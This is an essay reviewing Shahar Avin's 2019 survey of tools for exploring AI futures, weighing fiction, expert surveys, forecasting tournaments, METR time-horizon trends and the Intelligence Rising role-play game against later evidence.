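# Shahar Avin's 2019 review of methods for exploring the future of AI

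## The 2019 review and its case for a balanced portfolio

*Exploring artificial intelligence futures* (2019), a review article by Shahar Avin, compares nine kinds of method for thinking about where artificial intelligence (AI) may lead, from science fiction to role-play games. Avin finds that no single method is best, that some get more attention than they deserve and others less, and that the mix needs correcting.

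Avin works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre that studies dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He is an Assistant Research Professor, according to his staff page, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Shahar Avin*. According to CSER's *Shahar Avin*, his doctorate, in the history and philosophy of science, was on how to allocate public money among research projects, and he has worked as a software engineer. His research at CSER combines anthropological methods with agent-based modelling, which simulates the interactions of many actors who each follow their own rules. He also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on how people might use AI to cause harm.

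CSER dates the review to 17 January 2019. It appeared in volume 2 of the *Journal of AI Humanities*, on pages 171 to 193, and Open Book Publishers reprinted it in 2024 as chapter 8 of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, edited by SJ Beard and Tom Hobson. The reprint, Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), adds a list of highlights and a short headnote. One endnote cites a journal article from 2020, so the references are not identical to those of 2019. The description of AI still dates from almost four years before ChatGPT, and Avin's examples of what the technology could do are image classification, machine translation and the game of Go.

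### What the review is for

In the abstract of *Exploring artificial intelligence futures* (Cambridge repository copy), Avin says that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but claims two more modest uses for existing tools. They can widen the range of futures people consider, so that fewer developments catch them unprepared. They can also supply a common language and common models for arguing about which futures to aim for and which to avoid.

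Avin uses *tool* to mean any method of producing accounts of possible AI futures, including novels, surveys and graphs of computing power over time. The accounts themselves are *futures narratives*, whether people invent them, reason their way to them or play them out with others.

This aim makes success hard to check. Anyone can score a forecast once its date arrives, but it is much harder to show that a workshop made its participants less surprised by later events, and Avin proposes no way to do so. He also strays from his own standard when he marks down two of the nine tools for poor predictive power, since on his account none of the nine predicts reliably.

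Avin worries that discussions of AI's future focus too much on extremes. In the best cases, superintelligent machines serve human interests and solve problems people could not, including ageing and death. In the worst, a ruthless few control robot armies and personally tailored propaganda or, worse still, a superintelligence with the wrong goals makes the planet uninhabitable. Avin takes a phrase for this kind of discussion from a 2014 talk on synthetic biology. The biologist Drew Endy called it "the half pipe of doom", after the U-shaped ramp that skateboarders ride up one side and then the other. Avin wants more mapping of the possibilities in between.

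Avin's complaint is that extreme scenarios can crowd out others, in particular when a popular story keeps people from considering more nuanced ones. He does not argue that the extremes are unlikely. Someone who thinks human extinction is a real possibility, as many of his colleagues at a centre for existential risk presumably do, can have good reason to spend much of their time on it.

### The nine tools

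Avin's classification runs roughly from tools with a passive audience to tools whose audience helps make the story. In a table near the end of the review, he groups these tools into nine rows and rates how much of each already existed.

| Tool | What belongs to it | Abundance in 2019, as Avin rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional narratives | Novels, films, television and music, such as Asimov's *Robot* series and the *Terminator* films | "Overly abundant" |
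| Single-discipline futures exploration | Studies by economists, philosophers, physicists, AI researchers and others, each from their own field | Growing rapidly, with some disciplines still missing |
| Surveys | Questionnaires to experts and polls of the public | "Few key studies" |
| Interdisciplinary futures exploration | Joint work by experts from several fields, such as Stanford's hundred-year study of AI | Few, but growing rapidly |
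| Evidence synthesis | Structured gathering and weighing of existing studies for decision-makers | "Few" |
| Extrapolating data trends | Projecting measured progress, such as performance or computing power, into the future | Few key hubs; plenty of data, but scattered |
| Participatory futures workshops | Structured meetings in which experts and non-experts explore possible futures together | "None on long-term AI"; few on nearer issues such as self-driving cars |
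| Interactive fictions | Mostly video games, such as *Universal Paperclips* | Several, but few that were realistic and up to date |
| Role-play scenarios | Exercises in which people act as decision-makers and their interacting choices produce the story | "Few" |

The table's other three columns give the skills and resources each tool requires, its advantages and its limitations.

Much of what follows depends on the abundance ratings, which are best read as one well-placed observer's impressions. Avin reports no literature search or counts, and he sets no threshold for "few". The ratings also measure different things. The entry for surveys is about the number of studies, while the one for trends is about research hubs and data. Rating fiction "overly abundant" is a judgment that there is too much of it, but Avin never specifies the right amount.

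Scenario planning and computational modelling, two methods a reader might expect to find, have no rows of their own. In scenario planning, a group works out several plausible futures and prepares for each without picking the most likely. Avin treats it under workshops, as the older, more corporate practice that workshops descend from, and does not rate its abundance separately. Computational modelling comes up only in passing, for instance in a remark that mathematicians and physicists see the world through "information, models and mathematics". This is a curious gap, since Avin builds agent-based models himself, and it means the review does not assess whether modelling was overused or neglected in 2019.

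Avin acknowledges some of these limits. He describes the survey as illustrative and comprehensive but does not claim it is exhaustive. He calls his examples "strongly biased" by the region, languages and disciplines he knows and by his own preferences. He hopes the categories and their merits will hold up elsewhere and invites similar surveys from other standpoints.

Avin's choice of examples is clearly biased. Nearly all the fiction he names is in English, and some of the other examples are his own work. He uses the malicious-use report to represent interdisciplinary studies, lists a 2017 modification of *Civilization V* that he made with a collaborator under interactive fictions, and lists his paper on neglected dimensions of AI progress under data trends. This probably does little harm to his descriptions of what each tool can do, because a survey, for example, has much the same strengths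 in any country. The bias is more of a problem for the abundance column, where "None" means none that Avin knew of, as he says himself in the passage on workshops. He could easily have missed an exercise that a ministry ran in secret or wrote up only in Chinese.

### The portfolio argument

The conclusion of the review puts the classification to work. Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

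1. Every tool pays for its strengths. Tools that give deep, evidence-based analysis cover a limited range of questions and make it hard for outsiders to take part. Tools that bring in many perspectives tend to lose detail, or cost a great deal of time and facilitation.
2. It is therefore more useful to look at the whole "ecosystem" than to judge futures narratives one at a time. The things to ask are whether some narratives dominate people's imagination without good reason, and whether some tools and narratives get too little use.
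3. Looked at in this way, the mix of 2019 was short of one thing above all: role-play scenarios that are data-driven, realistic, integrative and participatory.
4. The mix should change accordingly. "A more balanced portfolio is called for."

The word *portfolio* occurs only in that sentence. It refers to the whole mix of tools in use, judged by which ones people overuse or neglect.

Avin's claim about trade-offs, that "no tool is strictly better than all other tools", is convincing but weaker than it looks, because it doesn't show that every tool deserves a place in the portfolio. Suppose tool A is better than tool B in every respect, while tool C is better than A in just one. Then no tool is best at everything, but B is still redundant. The case for a mix of tools requires the stronger claim that each tool catches something the others miss.

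The advantages column partly supports this, since most rows list a strength that looks distinctive. But some of the weaknesses overlap. Avin says that experts' predictions from within one discipline fail because of discontinuities and hidden feedback, and he gives much the same reasons why trends are hard to project. Investors protect themselves by holding assets that are unlikely to fall together, and two methods that miss the same sudden jump in AI's abilities don't provide that protection.

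It is sensible to judge the mix as a whole, since a public that has seen only films about robot uprisings may be badly misled, even though one such film misleads hardly anyone. But the half-pipe complaint is that too many narratives are about paradise or ruin, while the proposed remedy is a more varied set of tools. More varied tools need not produce more varied futures. A novel, a survey and a role-play could all describe the same arms race, while a shelf of novels could hold a hundred quite different futures. Avin himself grants that fiction may offer the richest and most diverse exploration of the subject. Varied tools might still produce more varied futures if people who play opposing roles tend to bargain and muddle through to outcomes that no single author would have written, but the review has no evidence on this.

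The abundance column does not explain the choice of role-play as the missing piece either. Avin rates role-play "few", but he gives evidence synthesis the same rating, and workshops have the emptiest entry in the table. He singles out role-play by further claiming that it can build on and integrate other tools and open them to a wider audience. This claim depends heavily on the four adjectives. A data-driven role-play would draw on trends and evidence syntheses, and an integrative and participatory one would do much of what interdisciplinary studies and workshops do. An exercise with all four qualities would be more a way of using several of the other tools at once than a separate tool. The idea is attractive, but in 2019 Avin described realistic and engaging AI role-play as an "unmet need", so he had no finished example to point to. The highlights he added in 2024 are a little broader, naming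 participatory tools generally, including workshops and scenarios as well as role-plays, as perhaps the most promising.

Intelligence Rising, the AI strategy game Avin helped to create, appears only in the reprint's 2024 headnote, not in the review itself. The headnote states that the review's finding about role-play "led directly" to the game's development.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) dates the game's free-form beginnings to 2018, and CSER's *Intelligence Rising* traces its inspiration to a role-play Avin joined in 2017. These dates are compatible with the headnote if it refers to the structured version, which came later in 2019. Still, Avin was already working on the kind of tool he found lacking when the review came out. People who notice a gap often try to fill it, so this doesn't make him wrong, but it is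 a reason to want someone else's opinion on whether this was the most important gap.

The review has least to offer on its call for balance. Avin assigns no weights to the tools and gives no way to judge whether one mix is more balanced than another. He also does not describe how to combine tools, so a reader faced with a survey and a trend line that disagree gets no help in deciding between them. He concedes much of this, writing that it is "less clear" how best to use each tool, how urgently and in which domains.

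The portfolio also has no owner who, like an investor, could decide how many novels, surveys and games about AI to include. Avin's answer is "critique and curation", and he sees a significant role in it for humanities scholars, the journal's natural readers. He thinks the task matters because developers, policymakers and publics interact partly through the narratives available to each of them. This is plausible, though he cites nothing for it or for anything else in the conclusion. A funder who took the advice in 2019 could have seen from the table that Avin knew of no workshop on long-term AI, but could not have worked out from it how many to fund or what to stop funding instead.

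## Fiction, expert judgement, surveys and data trends

With six of the nine tools, the audience mostly receives an account that someone else has finished. We can now check what Avin wrote about these six against almost eight years of AI progress, especially for surveys and trend lines, because those include dates and numbers.

### Fiction and expert books

Avin values fiction for its free imagination but doubts it as a guide to the future for four reasons. Writers have to earn a living, so they write what entertains, which may not be a good forecast. They also feel pressure to give AI a body, because robots are easier to film than algorithms, and this draws attention away from software and networks. Fiction also lacks diversity, mainly in what people see. Science fiction has given marginalised groups a voice, but a few popular works get most of the attention. Finally, nobody holds authors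 accountable for misleading the public about technology, because buyers and critics judge novels and films on other grounds.

The warning about robots has aged well. The systems that most surprised forecasters after 2022 were language models, which have no bodies.

The accountability problem seems less specific to fiction than Avin suggests. He thinks arguments in experts' non-fiction books tend to be good because the experts' reputations are at stake, but reputation is a weak safeguard if bold claims can build it as well as damage it. Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries* that AI researchers have made strong claims and bold predictions since the field's early days. He blames vague theory, the worldviews of the people involved and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI.

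Avin expects little from these books as predictions. An economist writes about jobs and productivity and a philosopher about the nature of intelligence, so each sees only part of the picture, and each has few chances to learn from past mistakes. He adds that disagreement among experts can paralyse readers, and that people with an interest in delay can exploit this. A Vox journalist described a similar problem after comparing the views of the AI researcher François Chollet and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Both were well informed and reasonable, but they contradicted each other on the pace of AI progress, and the journalist could not see how an outsider should choose between them. The article then turned to forecasters whose past predictions had been scored, which is one way for readers to deal with such disagreements.

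### Surveys of researchers

Avin argues that surveys reveal what people think but not why. He also warns that "all estimates could be flawed in the same way". Averaging many answers removes errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares.

The best-known example is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Avin cited the first, from 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. These included a question about when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question was about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecast for the first question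 is the average of probability curves fitted to each person's answers. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the year that included the launch of ChatGPT.

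The gap between the two right-hand columns is harder to explain. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the surveyed researchers put the two about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. In 2023, different people answered the two questions (1,714 for tasks, 774 for occupations), and only the occupations group had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering.

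A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. The survey gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023.

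So the survey is a poor source for the date itself. It is a better source for changes in opinion, because AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions each time. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years from 2022. But of the 18 narrower milestones that the 2016 survey also covered, researchers had moved 15 to later dates.

A newer panel addresses part of Avin's complaint by collecting the reasons behind forecasts as well as the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to survey AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others every month. In the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and participants wrote over 460,000 words of explanation, which is a lot to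 read.

The panel's eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is an easier target than AI Impacts' target, which included physical work, yet the panel's date is later than the one AI researchers gave in 2023.

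Question wording still causes problems in surveys. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on an online forum, describes how the institute once asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people were asked for a percentage, but about 750,000 times smaller when they were asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

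The post also objected to how the institute had reported one of the panel's results. Experts had estimated what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the institute had presented their average answer, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then changed the wording. Avin writes in his table that "misunderstanding is commonplace" in such cases.

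### Polls of the public

Avin treats public polls much like expert surveys. He warns against reading poll results as hard data on what people want, since many things affect the answers. He prefers the approach of a 2017 Royal Society study, which compared poll results with the views of groups who had discussed the questions with experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute also put the 2026 panel's questions to members of the public. Among the experts, 57.5% expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42.0% of the public. More experts also expected AI to make people better at solving problems (72.7%, compared with 48.6% of the public). Roughly two thirds of each group expected AI to damage relationships. The public expected slower technical progress than the experts did, so its pessimism cannot come simply from a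 belief that AI is about to become overwhelmingly powerful, but the cause is not clear from these figures.

### A tournament with scores

Survey forecasts for 2047 or 2050 cannot be checked for decades. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, included questions whose answers would be known much sooner. The participants were 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier competitions. They forecast and debated in four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

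By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The main finding of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* is that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and that both underestimated AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the details. Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. A fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025.

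| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Avin warned about this kind of shared error. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably across the 38 questions, but a median cannot correct the error when nearly everyone's forecast is too low. The four results all reflect the same surge in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. The participants were not biased towards caution about technology in general, since they expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than actually occurred.

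The experts did less well against simple rules. Individual participants did not beat a rule that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend, and even the combined forecasts did not beat the trend rule. The institute partly attributes this to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. At the start of 2025, a self-selected group, mostly junior AI professionals, predicted end-of-year scores on five tests of AI research skills. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast mostly right. The same people underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Most of them already expected fast progress, so a year of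 fast progress was likely to make them look better at forecasting than they were.

### Joint studies and evidence synthesis

Interdisciplinary studies should cover more ground than a book from one field and go deeper than a survey. Avin sees two main dangers. The group may settle into a shared and rather conservative view, or it may choose a topic too narrow to be useful or too broad to handle.

Avin's example of a focused study is the 2018 malicious-use report, which grew out of a workshop. The focus made the study manageable but excluded unintended harms, including those from a race between developers who neglect safety to get ahead. The report acknowledged that such dangers were real and urgent, but someone who relied on it alone would have learned little about them.

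The tournament offers some evidence on conservatism, because it also brought people from different fields into a structured argument. Both groups underestimated AI despite months of debate. The published scores do not separate forecasts made before the debate from those made after it, so they can't show whether or how the debate affected accuracy.

Avin rated evidence synthesis "few" and gave as an example the British Academy and the Royal Society's 2018 review of AI and work. He thought such reviews slow and laborious, and likely to suffer from patchy and fast-changing evidence. He was also wary of governments' own efforts to collect expert advice, because they depend on who takes part and tend to avoid the most uncertain or disputed questions, which may need the most attention. He also saw limits to what a national inquiry can do about a global technology.

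The International AI Safety Report partly meets that last objection. Governments launched it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The worry about speed has proved correct. The first full edition came out in January 2025, and by that October the team had begun publishing shorter updates between the yearly editions because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

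The evidence has also grown. In their 2018 review of AI and work, the two academies mostly weighed predictions. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a guide to Stanford's yearly compilation of AI data, reports that disruption to jobs has begun and that it hit young workers first. Such reviews may still be "few", but one regular report backed by governments can matter more than that count suggests.

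### Trend lines

Avin draws a sharp line between measurements of progress, which can be "largely uncontested", and projections from them, which he distrusts.

The most influential current series comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve for the chance of success $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:

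$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ stands for the model's ability and $\beta$ for how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which $p$ is one half, or $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

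By this measure progress has been extremely fast. On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) gives the main figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*: recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

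A forecast that extended METR's original trend would have been too low. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written when METR released an earlier revision, puts the old doubling time at seven months, or about threefold growth a year, and the newer pace at about tenfold a year. Its author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November, since doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year.

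People who knew the data well also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts a forecast she made that January, before she joined METR. The long-run trend pointed to a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her guess to 24 hours and put a one-in-five chance on more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, a new model's horizon was measured at about 12 hours, and the working-week horizon for November is close to the top of her range. In April and May, the expert panel's median forecast was that the horizon for 80% success, a stricter standard, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

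The measurements are disputed. METR warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and the margin of error on Cotra's 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's value instead. They also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both have gained a factor of ten. They do not dispute the exponential growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), similarly found that different treatments of the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while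 a systematic error in those timings could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

This is nearly the opposite of Avin's judgement. In METR's case, the level is disputed but the growth has been fairly dependable, although its speed changed once and the record covers only a few years.

The main objection is that METR's tasks are unlike most paid work, because they are self-contained and mostly have clear, automatic scoring. METR itself says that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculates that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. His comparison uses horizons converted from a different index of AI ability, which may explain some of the gap, but probably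 not all of it. METR's own update also supports this objection. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The numerical evidence shows that past forecasts tended to underestimate progress. Researchers moved their predicted dates earlier, and both groups in the tournament, Cotra and the expert panel all guessed too low. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they all failed to foresee the same run of progress.

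Surveys also contain the extremes that Avin complains about in fiction, which weakens the complaint. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many experts evidently take both extremes seriously, and they can't all have got the idea from fiction.

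If the time horizon is one working week in late 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year by about the middle of 2028. *METR Time Horizons* takes this pace, a tenfold increase each year, to suggest AGI in about three years, whereas the expert panel's median is 2050. Both forecasts are consistent with METR's data, but they rest on different views of how far success on tasks with checkable answers carries over to work that needs judgement.

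Past accuracy is little help in choosing between the experts and the superforecasters. In the tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions did not tend toward either high or low estimates of the long-term risks. More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

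## Workshops and role-play games

Avin's other three tools let the audience take part. People in workshops and role-plays help make the story, while video game players choose a path through it. There is much less evidence about these tools than about surveys or trend lines, and much of it comes from one game that Avin helped design.

### Avin's case for taking part

Avin thinks participatory workshops, such as some British ones on self-driving cars, can be highly valuable when a government supports them and both experts and non-experts commit to them, partly because the results then have some legitimacy as a guide to policy. The workshops take considerable time and money, since experts are busy, non-experts need a lot of tutoring, and someone has to pay for skilled facilitation.

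Avin discusses wargames under the same heading. Scenario planners work as one team, whereas a wargame puts people in opposing roles to see what strategies emerge. He reported knowing of no wargames on long-term AI, which is odd because he had played in one in 2017 and had been developing it with colleagues since. Perhaps he counted it as a role-play, which has its own row in his table, or thought that a game among a few researchers did not count as a participatory workshop. Either way, the "None" he gave workshops depends on a fine distinction.

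In the interactive fiction *Universal Paperclips*, the player is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The game is based on a thought experiment about the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that an extremely intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, including a foolish one. *Superintelligence*, Avin's modification of the strategy game *Civilization V*, puts the player in charge of a country. AI gives the country an advantage over its rivals, and the player can win by building a superintelligence, but an unsafe one may cause an existential catastrophe.

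Avin likes the huge number of combinations that such simulators allow. He thinks the simulators share the faults of fiction, and that small budgets further limit what they can represent. Even with more money, players could choose only from options the designers had supplied. A player of *Superintelligence* may find a surprising route through its rules, but cannot propose a kind of treaty that nobody programmed.

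Role-play avoids this problem because a person decides what each action leads to, so players can try anything. But the result depends heavily on who takes part. Avin warns that gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail the conversation, and that much depends on the facilitator, who runs the game. He found commercial role-playing games about AI entertaining but prone to the same failures as novels. He suggested that experts develop scenarios with other tools and then circulate them as templates for other people to play.

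### How Intelligence Rising began

The idea for Intelligence Rising predates Avin's review, although the 2024 headnote credits the review with leading to the game. According to CSER, the game was inspired by a three-person role-play exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, "which did not end well". Gruetzemacher and colleagues date the first exercise to July 2017, a year and a half before the review came out, and say that Avin, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page explored it.

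For the next two years the game had almost no rules. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants in roles such as president, general, company head and campaigner. As a rule of thumb, the organisers told players that one action in ten should be one they thought only 10% likely. One game in Cambridge ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a fairly contented public living on a universal basic income, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. Sources in the game's world confirmed that someone had built artificial general intelligence, but their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

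A five-day design workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 produced the first fully structured version of the role-play game. The early games probably influenced the review at least as much as the review influenced this later version.

A second design workshop followed in February 2020, and the game then moved online because of the pandemic. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen it since 2022. A standard session takes about four hours, usually has four to twelve players, and covers ten to fourteen years of imagined history.

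### One turn of the game

The 2019 tabletop version has four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn stands for two years.

Each turn starts with negotiation. Each team then chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, such as offering visas to foreign researchers or blockading Taiwan. This limit makes teams prioritize. Each team also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances players need before they can attempt others. Teams can keep their policy actions and research secret, and each team commits before knowing what the others have chosen.

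The facilitator then works out what happens. Each team has a budget and scores for "soft power", "hard power" and "cyber power", which help determine whether its actions succeed. If China secretly tries to break into Alphabet's computers, for example, the facilitator can compare the two teams' cyber power and roll dice. The facilitator tells teams the results of secret moves privately and announces the rest as news.

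Research also depends on dice. In the version that Avin and colleagues described in 2020, a team rolled one die for each unit of "talent" it put into a project. They do not give the score a team needed, so suppose, purely as an invented example, that a project succeeds if any die shows a six. With $n$ dice the chance of success is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^n$$

which is 42% for three dice and 67% for six. Under this made-up rule, doubling the talent helps a lot but guarantees nothing, and a weaker team can still get there first.

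The online version simplified the tree to two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is radically transformative AI (RTAI), meaning AI with effects on the scale of the farming or industrial revolutions. When a team deploys RTAI, a final dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

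### What happened in 43 games

Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. They published their account in the journal *Futures* in 2025. After each game the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recording the main events and how strongly eleven themes had featured, but forms exist for only 17 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client. For many of the others, the account relies on the facilitators' memories, in some cases several years later.

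The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, led the effort to collect the lessons. He gave each facilitator the forms from that person's own games. The three facilitators separately listed answers to three agreed questions about what decision-makers should know, which storylines recurred and how their own views had changed. They then grouped the answers together on a virtual board. Listing answers separately was a sensible precaution, but the three had been swapping lessons for years, so their answers were not independent.

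Espionage was one of the most common events. Teams stole research from each other, often in secret, and players who had led for most of a game could find near the end that a rival had taken everything. Teams also tended to form national blocs. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often spent most of their turns at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. American companies usually sided with their government too, but more often acted without its knowledge.

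In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching RTAI. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly in only a few games, and at least one team usually broke the agreement.

In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety, and the facilitator almost always explicitly offered the team about to deploy RTAI the choice to wait. No team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Players did sometimes hold back at an earlier stage, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that pausing before the most advanced systems often prevented catastrophe.

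This is more telling because so many of the players already knew about the dangers. In at least 25 of the games, more than half the players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. But deployment comes at the end of a long session, so a player who waits may miss it, while a player who gambles and loses suffers no real harm. The online rules also set victory conditions for each team. The games therefore show that knowing about a risk does not stop people from taking it in a game, but they are weaker evidence of how a company board would act with real lives at stake.

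The designers made the technology tree faster than they expected AI to progress, partly to challenge players' assumptions and partly so that the world's politics would still be recognisable when RTAI arrived. In 2020 they listed this as a limitation and warned players about it after every game. By 2024 they thought the game's faster pace had been closer to events than their own expectations. They give no score for this, and they acknowledge that the game missed the role of start-ups and openly released models.

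### How much the rules decide

Some of the patterns were built into the game's rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. They then report that governments in the game are slow and reactive. The players contributed to this result, since they could have acted early and mostly did not, but it is not independent evidence that real governments will fall behind.

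The same goes for several other findings. Nationalising a company is harder for the American team partly because the facilitator makes the team pass extra tests, which represent opposition in Congress or the courts. After a treaty, the facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat, and the question itself can prompt players to consider cheating.

The rules also make races more likely to end badly. If several teams deploy RTAI in the last turn, each rolls separately for safety, and one failure is enough to spoil the outcome. If each team had a 70% chance of success, to use an invented figure, two teams would both succeed only 49% of the time. The facilitators find it unacceptable that humanity's survival so often comes down to dice, but they chose to use dice because nobody knows how hard it will be to make RTAI safe. That reason is fair, but it makes the role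 of chance an assumption of the game rather than a finding.

The findings about blocs and deployment are more credible, because players could easily have acted differently, but they may still depend on who played. Of the 43 games, 21 were in Britain, 7 were in the United States, and 8 were fully online. Only one was in Asia, in Singapore. The organisers found groups by word of mouth, and five of the games were at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

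This is a particular problem for what the games seem to show about China, because they mostly reflect how Europeans and Americans imagine Chinese officials. Players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, and the facilitators write that they have become more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. However, the facilitators doubt that players who feel confident in a role portray it accurately, and they noticed that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

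Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They point out that the three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and are similar in age, gender and academic background. They reply that Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching exercise, though still useful for exploring plausible futures, and that other teams should build and run their own games and compare the results. That is a good answer to the charge that the game is a poor experiment, but it fits less well with the paper's recommendations, one of which is that governments should consider options for nationalising AI companies early.

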